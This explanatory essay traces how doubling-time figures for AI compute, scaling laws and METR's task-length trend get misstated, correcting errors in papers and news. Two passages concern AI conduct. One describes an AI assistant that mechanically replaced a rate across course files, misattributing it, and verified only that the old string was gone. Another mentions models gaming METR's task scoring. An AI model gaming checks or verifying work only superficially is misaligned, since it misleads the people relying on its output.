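Today, "compute doubles every so many months" may refer to a number of operations, a speed, a sum of money or a supply of electricity. The table below converts several recent rates to the same unit.

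| Quantity | Window | Growth per year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in frontier language-model training runs | Since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2022–2025 | 3.3× | 7 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | Since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 |
| Speed of the leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 |
| Electrical power of OpenAI's computing capacity | 2023–2025 | 3.1× | 7.4 |
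| OpenAI's spending on compute | To late 2026 | 3× | 7.6 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 2023–2026 | 4× | 6.0 |
| Capacity for running AI agents | One year, to late 2026 | 4.6× | 5.5 |

The figures for chips come from Epoch AI's estimates of sales by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and other makers. Epoch converts every chip into H100-equivalents using peak 8-bit speed, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The seven-month doubling time (interval 6 to 8) is a fit to the computing power sold in each quarter since 2022, but the accompanying chart text describes it as growth in the total capacity available. If sales grow at a constant rate, total capacity eventually grows at the same rate. When sales growth slows, however, the total grows faster than sales for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025 while new installations grew 2.7-fold, which are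 doubling times of 7.6 and 8.4 months.

The selection of chipmakers also slightly affects the seven-month doubling time. Epoch has data on Nvidia from 2022 but on Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch regards the gap as minor because those three account for under 10% of total production up to the first quarter of 2024. But the trend is fitted to quarterly sales, and the three made up about 25% of the computing power sold in that quarter. If their share had been as large before 2024, the growth rate would fall from 3.3× to about 3× a year, still within Epoch's interval of 2.7 to 4.1.

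Epoch AI published the nine-month doubling time in October 2026, so the commonly quoted seven months for chips is no longer current. Epoch also found hints of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training runs can grow faster than the supply of chips because even the largest run uses a small share of them. By early 2026 the world had AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. Together they could have repeated Grok 4's training in little more than a day, if they did 16-bit arithmetic at half their 8-bit speed and reached a third of their peak, the fraction OpenAI assumed for GPUs in 2018. But if training compute grows 5× a year while chip capacity grows 2.5×, the largest run's share of that capacity doubles every year. Epoch expects that the leading companies may take a much larger share within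 a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on how fast the industry can produce chips.

Most of the growth in training compute so far has come from larger clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers more than 500 machines, finds that the leading ones doubled in speed every nine months, while their cost and power needs doubled every year. Training compute grew faster than the speed of these machines, and training runs have also become longer.

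Training compute is also much narrower than a company's compute budget, because published estimates generally cover only the final run that produced the released model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Epoch's ranges for the size, length and hourly price of the final run for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model at the time, imply a cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. Most of the remaining spending went to other models and experiments, which a trend in final runs leaves out.

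OpenAI now reports its compute in gigawatts. Its *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* gives 0.2 in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and summarises this as compute growing 3× a year. Gigawatts measure electrical power, so growth in operations per second also depends on energy efficiency. If efficiency doubles every 22.7 months, the rate that O'Neill and colleagues fitted, 3.1× a year in power is about 4.4× a year in operations per second, which is close to Epoch's estimate of about 4× for OpenAI.

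Spending can also grow at a different rate from operations, because the price of an operation falls over time. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The table's figure for running AI agents comes from an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Capacity measured only in 8-bit operations doubled every 8.7 months.

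### From training compute to AI capability

Some restatements of the training-compute trend are careful. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that compute for notable systems had doubled "roughly every six months on average", names Epoch as its source and gives the exact 5.6 months and the time window in a footnote. The footnote is useful because the rounding has a large effect. Over the 13 years covered, doubling every six months gives growth of about 67 million-fold, while the paper reports 350 million-fold.

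More often the metric changes. In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for AI Impacts, Garfinkel reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had used the trend to argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) might be near. Garfinkel argued that the data could just as easily support the opposite conclusion. But he too rounded the rate, to three months, which gives five times as much growth over five years as 3.4 months does.

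By December 2019, at least one headline had replaced compute with performance. IP Carrier's blog post *AI Performance Now Exceeds Moore's Law Rates* (2019) cites the 2019 edition of the *AI Index Report* for the 3.4-month figure. The text discusses compute and correctly describes the metric and the largest training runs, so the drift is in the title and in an opening phrase about "artificial intelligence improvement".

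In OpenAI's article, Amodei and Hernandez chose compute per model because they thought it was the number most likely to correlate with how powerful the best models were. They also wrote that more compute seemed to lead predictably to better performance. But a correlation doesn't make compute and capability proportional, and without a unit for capability, nobody can measure whether it doubles every 3.4 months.

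Restatements change the time period just as often. *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* (2023) states that the compute needed for each new AI model had doubled every 3.4 months over the past decade. OpenAI had measured only the largest training runs, over five years. The paper also says that the doubling time had been two months since 2020, but the same paragraph gives figures of 341 million petaflops (units of 10¹⁵ operations) for GPT-3 and 21 billion for GPT-4. That is 62-fold growth in 34 months, or a doubling every 5.7 months. Doubling every two months would have produced 131,000-fold growth.

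In 2026, Tech Jack Solutions, a technology company, credited Epoch with finding that frontier training compute was growing about 44× a year. Epoch's published rates are between 4× and 5×, and one of them is 4.4×, so the most likely cause of the error is a lost decimal point. Over three years, the error would inflate 85-fold growth to about 85,000-fold.

### "Every 100 days"

One variant of the claim gives the doubling time in days. In their long survey *Intelligent Computing*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2022) state without a citation that the computing power AI requires "is doubling every 100 days" and will rise more than a millionfold in five years. Elsewhere in the survey they give OpenAI's figure of 3.4 months, or 103 days, so the 100 days is probably that figure rounded. People had also quoted a 100-day doubling in the early days of the internet, and the familiar figure may have helped the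 new claim spread.

The two halves of the survey's sentence are inconsistent. Doubling every 100 days for five years gives about 18.3 doublings, or 314,000-fold growth, which is almost exactly what OpenAI had measured between 2012 and 2017. A millionfold increase in five years would require doubling every 92 days. The survey also turned a past trend in the largest training runs into a forecast of the computing power that AI as a whole requires.

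*The computing power required for AI will increase*, a post on a company website, then quoted a sentence by Zhu and colleagues as the finding of "a new study". They had reviewed other people's work and had not measured this themselves, but the word "study" made their passing remark look like a result.

The figure reached a much larger audience through the World Economic Forum's website. Ammanath wrote in *How to manage AI's energy demand* (April 2024) that the computational power needed to sustain AI's rise was doubling roughly every 100 days, which is growth of 12.6× a year. The article also puts growth in the energy needed to run AI at 26% to 36% a year. If both rates applied to the same computing, its energy efficiency would have to improve nine- or tenfold every year. Leading hardware improves by less than 1.5× a year.

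In July the World Economic Forum (2024) repeated the claim in another article on energy, which also gives an estimate that training GPT-4 took 50 times as much electricity as training GPT-3. This is roughly consistent with Epoch's compute estimates for the two models, which differ by a factor of 67. At the 100-day rate, compute would have grown more than a thousandfold between the models' release dates. The error mattered because these articles were about electricity demand. They applied a growth rate for the few largest training runs of 2012 to 2017 to everything that data centres do, most of which was not training, by Ammanath's own figures.

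### A course that corrected the wrong number

An online textbook on conversational AI shows how a correction can cause drift. It had given an "AI doubling rate" of 3.4 months, applying it sometimes to training compute and sometimes to AI capabilities. *Doubling Rate Correction* (2025), a log from 16 November, records an instruction to an AI assistant to change every reference to this rate to seven months and cite METR. METR's seven-month figure, however, was a doubling time for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

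The assistant made six changes in four files. Three were to passages about capabilities or performance, and the new rate at least concerned something related. The other three were to passages about training compute, in the glossary, a quiz answer and a list of common questions. These now stated that AI training compute had doubled about every seven months, a rate METR had not measured.

According to the log, the old figure came from research on training compute and the new one from tests of task completion, and the different rates should be discussed separately. But the assistant replaced one number with the other everywhere, then searched the files for "3.4 months", which could only confirm that the old number was gone. A student who now checks the reference will find seven months in METR's work, but that figure describes task completion rather than training compute.

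The seven-month doubling time happens to be closer than the 3.4-month one to Epoch's current estimate of 5.2 months for training compute. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months gives growth of about 205,000-fold, every 5.2 months about 3,000-fold, and every seven months about 380-fold.

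## Scaling laws: from fitted loss curves to general claims about AI progress

Trends in training compute show how fast companies have added computing power, but not how much their models improved as a result. Scaling laws address this with a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error, called its loss, to its size, training data and training compute. The formula doesn't include time, so it gives a yearly rate of improvement only when combined with a forecast of how fast compute will grow. In public statements, however, scaling laws have come to mean that AI will keep getting more intelligent as long as companies keep spending.

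### The first formula

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2.3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) is about the same as the loss from guessing among ten equally likely tokens. Even an ideal model would have some loss, because text is never fully predictable.

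Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. They found that loss followed a power law in each of three quantities, as long as the other two were plentiful:

L = (k/x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the training compute, and k is a constant fitted separately for each. The exponent α is 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute.

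With exponents this small, the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Ten times more compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by 11%. Halving it would take about a million (2²⁰) times more compute. Kaplan and colleagues pointed out these diminishing returns.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also estimates how best to divide a compute budget C between model size and training data. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so a bigger model leaves less compute for data. In the paper's fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73, which leaves C^0.27 for data. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much data. The paper concludes that "big models may be more important than big data."

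### Chinchilla's rule for model size and data

Two years later a team at DeepMind reached a different rule. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal model, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in three ways how the best model size grows with compute and got exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow about equally. With a thousand times as much compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 155 times as large and 6.5 times as much data, while an exponent of 0.5 gives 32 times as much of each.

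DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as its earlier Gopher model, which had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. It had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with about 1.7 for GPT-3. Developers then moved towards smaller models trained on more text.

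Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to training schedules. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run and measured losses partway through, which made short training look worse than it was. Most of its models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's.

### Two corrections in 2024

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI (2024, *Chinchilla Scaling*) tried to reproduce DeepMind's third estimate, which used the formula with a floor. The original data were not public, so they recovered about 240 runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart. They found that DeepMind's constants fitted those runs poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them up, as a lead author of the Chinchilla paper confirmed. A confidence interval as narrow as the one published for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455,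 would have required some 600,000 training runs.

The paper had also rounded one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens. (The precise value remained in comments in the paper's source file.) The faulty constants imply that the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected ones give about 20, in line with DeepMind's other two methods and with Chinchilla itself. The popular rule was therefore right despite the errors in the formula behind it, but other researchers had already used the faulty constants in their own work.

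The disagreement with Kaplan was largely a difference in metric. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, observed that Kaplan's team had left out embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, while DeepMind had counted all parameters. The omission matters mainly for small models. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings make up about 4.5% of a model with a billion other parameters, but 83% of one with a million. When they simulated DeepMind's formula over Kaplan's range of model sizes, counting parameters as Kaplan did, they got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78.

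Pearce and Song then trained five tiny models. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings. Changing the training schedule moved the exponent only between 0.46 and 0.58, which is evidence against DeepMind's explanation, though only at a very small scale. Pearce and Song report that another group also attributed most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team counted parameters, and smaller parts to a warm-up phase too long for small models and to incomplete tuning.

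The floor explains another difference between the two studies. The table compares Kaplan's formula with the corrected Chinchilla formula at the same amounts of compute, split optimally between model size and data.

| Training compute, operations | Loss by Kaplan's formula | Loss by the corrected Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 2.64 | 2.55 |
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 2.31 |
| 10²² | 2.10 | 2.14 |
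| 10²³ | 1.87 | 2.03 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.66 | 1.96 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.48 | 1.91 |

Kaplan's formula and the corrected one, which adds a floor to the loss, agree to within 4% over the range of the experiments, which ended at a few times 10²¹ operations. The comparison is rough because the teams used different text and counted compute differently. At 10²⁵ operations, half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, Kaplan's formula gives a loss 22% lower than the corrected one. In the corrected formula, each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining gap above the floor, but that gap is a shrinking part of the total loss, so going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations lowers the loss by only 2.4%. Leaving out the floor causes forecasting errors. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), a power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for a 12-billion-parameter model.

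### How far the fits hold

An impressive recent test of scaling laws is Delphi, a series of language models from the Marin project, which develops models in the open. According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one model in the series, the team recorded a forecast in advance for its largest run, which used 10²³ operations. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the run and came within 0.2% of the final loss.

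This success depended on a careful procedure. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the Delphi team's forecasts for the seven largest runs missed by 0.018 nats on average, while a plain Chinchilla formula fitted to the small runs missed by 0.149. The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a new law to small particle-physics models and predicted five larger ones, trained with up to 113 times more compute, to within 0.66%.

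In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) applied the standard fitting method to four published series of training runs, then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. Extrapolated to 300 times the largest run, these fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of the spread came from poor optimisation, since the standard fits had errors between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But in an artificial example, estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

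Scaling laws can accurately predict the loss of a planned run and still give widely different estimates of the compute needed to reach a target loss, because loss changes slowly with compute. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, raising compute fourteenfold from 10²⁴ operations lowers the loss by only 2.7%.

The rule for dividing compute between model size and data also depends on the formula used. Hoffmann's version adds separate terms for size and data, as if they didn't interact. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that they do, and that the additive formula is inaccurate when a model has far too much or too little data for its size. Adding one exponent cut the average error on their largest runs from 5.2% to 0.7%, but on another team's runs only from 2.5% to 2.3%. Yet the two formulas recommend increasingly different ratios of tokens to parameters as compute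 grows, with a hundredfold difference at the compute of frontier models.

### From loss to "intelligence"

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *Three Observations* (February 2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it, naming training compute, data and inference compute (the computation a model uses when it answers). The essay gives no unit for intelligence and cites no measurement of it.

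One reading makes the sentence true by definition. Taking logarithms of the corrected Chinchilla formula gives

−ln(L − E) = 0.178·ln C + constant

so if intelligence means the left-hand side, it does equal the log of training compute, apart from a scale and a starting point. On this definition, going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ operations adds exactly as much intelligence as going from 10²⁰ to 10²¹, although it lowers the loss by only 0.05 nats instead of 0.25. Most readers will take the word to mean the ability to do things, and for that the link to loss has to be measured.

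Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss leads to better results on language tasks, but wrote that it would be important to find out. Chinchilla was early evidence that it does. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) adds that models trained on repeated text and on paraphrased text fall on a single curve relating loss to task results.

Performance on individual tasks is much less regular than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that results on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Results on the others were noisy, rose and then fell, got worse, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On one question-answering test, models trained on one body of web text looked better than models trained on another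 when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages, but worse when they measured it on programming code.

The 39% figure understates how often scale helps, because it counts tasks where performance jumps suddenly as failures of prediction, even though larger models do better on them. But it does rule out a general formula for converting loss into ability.

The Delphi team forecast the loss of its largest run to within 0.2%, but an ordinary scaling law was much less accurate at forecasting the same model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The model solved 25.9% of the problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) found that a scaling law for accuracy, fitted to the smaller models, forecast a score 13 percentage points too low. Models trained with fewer than 10²² operations had scored close to zero, so there was almost no trend to extend.

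Critics drop the original metric as readily as enthusiasts do. *Can bigger-is-better 'scaling laws' keep AI improving forever*, a sceptical 2025 article in The Conversation, introduces the laws as rules of thumb connecting a model's size with its capabilities. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen's essay on GPT-3, handles this better. Its claim that larger networks develop new abilities is far broader than any fitted formula, but the essay gives that claim a separate name and labels it a hypothesis.

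### From a fitted range to "arbitrary amounts of money"

Altman added that developers can apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and still see "continuous and predictable gains". Gains have been continuous wherever researchers have fitted the curve, but "arbitrary" extends the claim beyond the range they measured. Hoffmann's team fitted its laws to training runs of at most about 3 × 10²¹ operations. Chinchilla's training run used about 200 times as many, and Grok 4's used about 170,000 times as many, by Epoch AI's estimate.

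Kaplan and colleagues had calculated where their law would fail. Under their formulas, the best use of compute adds data so slowly that a shortage of data must eventually keep the loss above the predicted trend. They estimated that this would happen at about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten. Grok 4 used nearly 600 times as much. Applied to Grok 4, the 2020 formula gives a loss of 1.22 nats, below the floor of 1.82 in the corrected Chinchilla fit. Floors depend on the text, so this comparison is only a warning sign, but Kaplan and colleagues had said that the trend must level off.

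Existing data may be unable to show where the loss floor is. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fitted two formulas to the same 117 training runs. Hoffmann's formula gave a floor of 0.22 with an average error of 1.03%, while a more flexible formula gave a floor of zero with an average error of 0.82%. The two are almost indistinguishable over the measured range, so neither supports a claim about what unlimited spending would achieve.

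Continuous gains can also be very small. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model trained with 10²² operations has a loss of 2.14. No amount of additional compute could halve that loss, because 1.07 is below the formula's minimum.

### From a static relation to a yearly rate

To get a yearly rate from a scaling law, a forecaster has to assume how fast compute grows. If training compute grows 5× a year, Epoch AI's current figure for frontier language models, the corrected formula implies that the gap above the floor shrinks by 25% a year and halves every 29 months. If compute only doubled each year, by the same formula the gap would shrink by 12% a year and take five and a half years to halve. Better algorithms also change the law's constants, so the forecaster has to predict those changes too.

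Altman's 2024 post *The Intelligence Age* states that deep learning "got predictably better with scale" and that superintelligence is possible "in a few thousand days". That timeline can't come from a scaling law, because scaling laws have no variable for time or superintelligence.

*Three Observations* does contain a yearly rate, but it is for cost. Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, which is a halving every 3.6 months. His example is a fall of about 150-fold in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Over fifteen months that would be 55-fold a year, which doesn't match the stated rate. Both figures are still evidence about prices, which can follow a trend without a scaling law. Altman then compared his rate with Moore's law at "2x every 18 months", the version Moore disowned.

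Scaling laws also enter formal forecasts. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list them among the inputs that carry "genuine predictive signal", because they "have shown empirical regularity". That is fair as a description of loss, but the report defines artificial general intelligence mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work, which no scaling law measures. A forecast therefore needs evidence linking loss to that ability, and separate evidence linking compute to a date. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that the field has few forecasts old enough to check.

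### Reinforcement learning, inference and revenue

Kaplan and Hoffmann measured pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers or actions. Its objective isn't next-token loss, so their 2020 and 2022 exponents don't apply. A law for reinforcement learning needs its own metric and training runs. Van Adrichem and colleagues mention making reinforcement learning predictable from small experiments as a possible future use of their method.

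Inference compute was not a variable in either formula, although Altman's sentence includes it. The simplest way to spend more of it is to let a model try repeatedly. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model solves a task one time in ten, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one correct answer to 65%, but if it solves the task one time in a thousand, a hundred attempts raise it to only 9.5%. Someone also has to recognise the right answer. Any returns from inference compute follow a separate curve that varies from task to task.

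Altman's case for continued investment depends almost entirely on the third of his observations, that the socioeconomic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential in nature". From this he concludes that "we see no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop". Suppose intelligence is I = ln R, where R is the resources spent, and value is only exponential, V = e^(kI). Then V = R^k, and value grows faster than spending only if k is greater than 1. A super-exponential relation removes that condition, because value would eventually outgrow any fixed power of spending. *Three Observations* offers no data on how value varies with intelligence, so the observation that the investment case depends on gets its credibility from the best-supported of the three.

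OpenAI's account of its growth in computing capacity, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, applies the word "scales" to a company. Its three yearly compute figures can't establish a scaling law for a business. A fit of revenue to compute would also have to separate out the effects of changes in OpenAI's products, prices and number of users over the same years.

### The best case for the broad use

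The reputation of scaling laws is partly deserved. Loss has followed smooth curves in models trained on web text, code and particle physics data, and careful fits to smaller runs have predicted the loss of runs a hundred or more times larger to within 1%. A company deciding whether to pay for a larger training run has better evidence about the loss the model will reach than most industries have about how a new product will perform.

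The best evidence for Altman's logarithmic claim comes from van Adrichem and colleagues, who made benchmarks gradually easier, for example by showing a model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. Without hints, Delphi models trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored near zero on GSM8K. With half the words of the solution visible, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7%, and scores rose smoothly with size. The smaller models had also been improving, but the test without hints was too hard to show it.

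Apart from adjustments for a minimum and a maximum score, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = σ(β₁·log₁₀C + β₂·H + β₃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

H is the amount of help, and the βs are fitted constants. The expression in brackets acts as a measure of ability at that benchmark, and it rises by β₁ with every tenfold increase in compute. This is Altman's claim applied to one benchmark instead of to intelligence. The formula also forecasts well. One version, fitted to models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, predicted the 25.9% score of the largest Delphi model to within 3 points. Across several model families and benchmarks, the median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary scaling laws.

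In this form, the claim no longer covers arbitrary spending or inference compute. Researchers must refit β₁ for each model family and benchmark, and for some families C is the number of parameters instead of compute. The largest Delphi model used about a five-thousandth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

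## METR's time horizon: a trend restated while it is still being measured

The evaluation organisation METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before an AI model becomes as likely to fail as to succeed. This is easier for people outside machine learning to picture than the loss that a scaling law predicts. When METR plots these lengths on a logarithmic axis against release dates, they fall roughly on a straight line, and people quote its slope as a doubling time. METR revised its figures in January, March and November 2026, so a writer can now misstate the trend by quoting an earlier version.

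### From timed humans to a doubling time

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the time horizon method in March 2025. It argued that AI agents fail more often because they struggle to string many actions together than because they lack the skill for any one step. The time humans took to complete a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, so it could serve as a measure of difficulty.

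METR starts with a suite of automatically scorable tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results, contractors with an average of about five years' experience attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts (for two times, the square root of their product). Where no reliable time exists, METR uses an estimate. Each AI model then attempts every task several times, and reviewers re-score runs in which the model gamed the scoring.

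METR fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β·(ln h − ln t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here t is the task's length in human time and p is the predicted probability of success. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate p is

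h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 imply a 50% horizon of roughly 12 hours and a slope of roughly 0.6. A model with those values would have a 75% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 40% chance of completing a 24-hour one, and its 80% horizon would be only 71 minutes.

Finally, METR fits a straight line to the logarithms of frontier models' horizons, and the slope gives the doubling time, as it does for chips and disks. But each point is itself the result of a fit, and its unit depends on how fast a few hundred people worked. METR also selects both the models and the tasks.

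### Seven months and the first revision

METR found in 2025 that the time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) gave the historical doubling time as about 210 days, or 6.9 months, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. By January 2026, the same method gave 196 days with newer models included. METR still put "7 months" beside that number, although it is 6.4 months. Over five years, doubling every 196 days produces about 1.7 times as much growth as doubling every 7 months.

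The January 2026 release, Time Horizon 1.1, enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, mostly because of confusing descriptions, faulty scoring and tasks that models could game. The number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to software from the UK AI Security Institute, which made only a small difference.

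The results depend heavily on the measurement window:

| Version and window | Doubling time, days (interval) | Months | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2019–2025 | 196 (162–223) | 6.4 | 13× |
| First version, since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 5.4 | 21× |
| Version 1.1, since 2023 | 131 (107–161) | 4.3 | 48× |
| First version, since 2024 | 109 | 3.6 | 105× |
| Version 1.1, since 2024 | 89 | 2.9 | 303× |

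The long-run doubling time was 196 days in both versions, partly because of how METR designed the revision. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed substantial changes to the program that runs the tests. The long-run trend line for version 1.1 therefore uses the old values for those three models, which cover the years before 2023.

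The rate since 2023 changed because version 1.1 lowered the estimates at the start of the trend line and raised those at the end. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. From the earlier GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, the time horizon doubled 5.7 times in the first version of the estimates and 6.5 times in version 1.1. METR described progress as about 20% more rapid, but that figure is the fall in the doubling time; the number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

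METR published its revised estimates alongside the old ones. It acknowledged that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the quantity being measured had also changed a little. It attributed this to the lack of a rigid rule for choosing tasks.

Whether growth sped up is a separate question from whether METR reported it properly. There is also evidence of some acceleration outside METR's suite. Epoch AI found it on three metrics, mostly about programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, so the faster rate may not apply to work that is harder to check.

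### A penalty term and a shortage of long tasks

On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The program had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. A flatter curve moves the 50% point towards longer tasks for strong models and shorter tasks for weak ones. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and because there have been 6.5 doublings since GPT-4, it would lengthen the doubling time by only about 5%. The mistake therefore mattered much more for statements about the latest model than for the trend.

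The more serious problem was that the best models were nearly beyond the range the test could measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the leading model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and now thought that guess was too conservative. But she did not take the 12 hours literally. METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 longest tasks, and no task was longer than 30 hours. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing suite.

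METR tested how much the Opus 4.6 figure depended on choices in the analysis. When it changed the data so that the model solved every task under 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this improved its record. A few failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses the 50% line later. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon nearly doubles.

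The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the suite is public, and without that part the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a handful of optimisation problems on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those problems, so the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can sway the result. METR found that most reasonable alternatives lower recent 50% horizons but keep them within the published intervals, which are very wide.

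### The November update and a rewritten original

METR published its next revision on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities were getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes much longer tasks and a larger number of open-ended ones.

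The new rate reached many readers second-hand. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites the news site The Information for a doubling every 3.6 months, and for the finding that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives no measurement window for the 3.6 months, so readers cannot tell whether progress has sped up or slowed down. The rate would be an acceleration compared with January's figure for models since 2023 (4.3 months), but a slowdown compared with January's figure for models since 2024 (2.9 months).

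Both news articles also wrongly report that METR's original plot showed task length doubling every four months. METR's original result was seven months. A companion item, Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), attributes the four-month figure to MIT Technology Review, but it paraphrases the magazine, so the mistake could have come from either publication. Newsroom America's longer article states the figure as fact without the attribution, and Faisal's article, published two days later, also states it as fact.

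The four-month figure probably comes from a later or narrower measurement. METR's January figure for models since 2023 rounds to four months, and METR had already suggested in 2025 that growth might have sped up the year before. Attaching that rate to the original plot makes the doubling time seem almost unchanged. Readers of these articles see it fall from four months to 3.6, but the published headline figures fell from seven months to 3.6. Over two years, a doubling time of seven months gives 11-fold growth, four months gives 64-fold and 3.6 months gives about 100-fold.

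Faisal's headline also changes the metric. A "week's worth" of work could be forty separate one-hour jobs, but METR counts only coherent tasks that people can't easily split up. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

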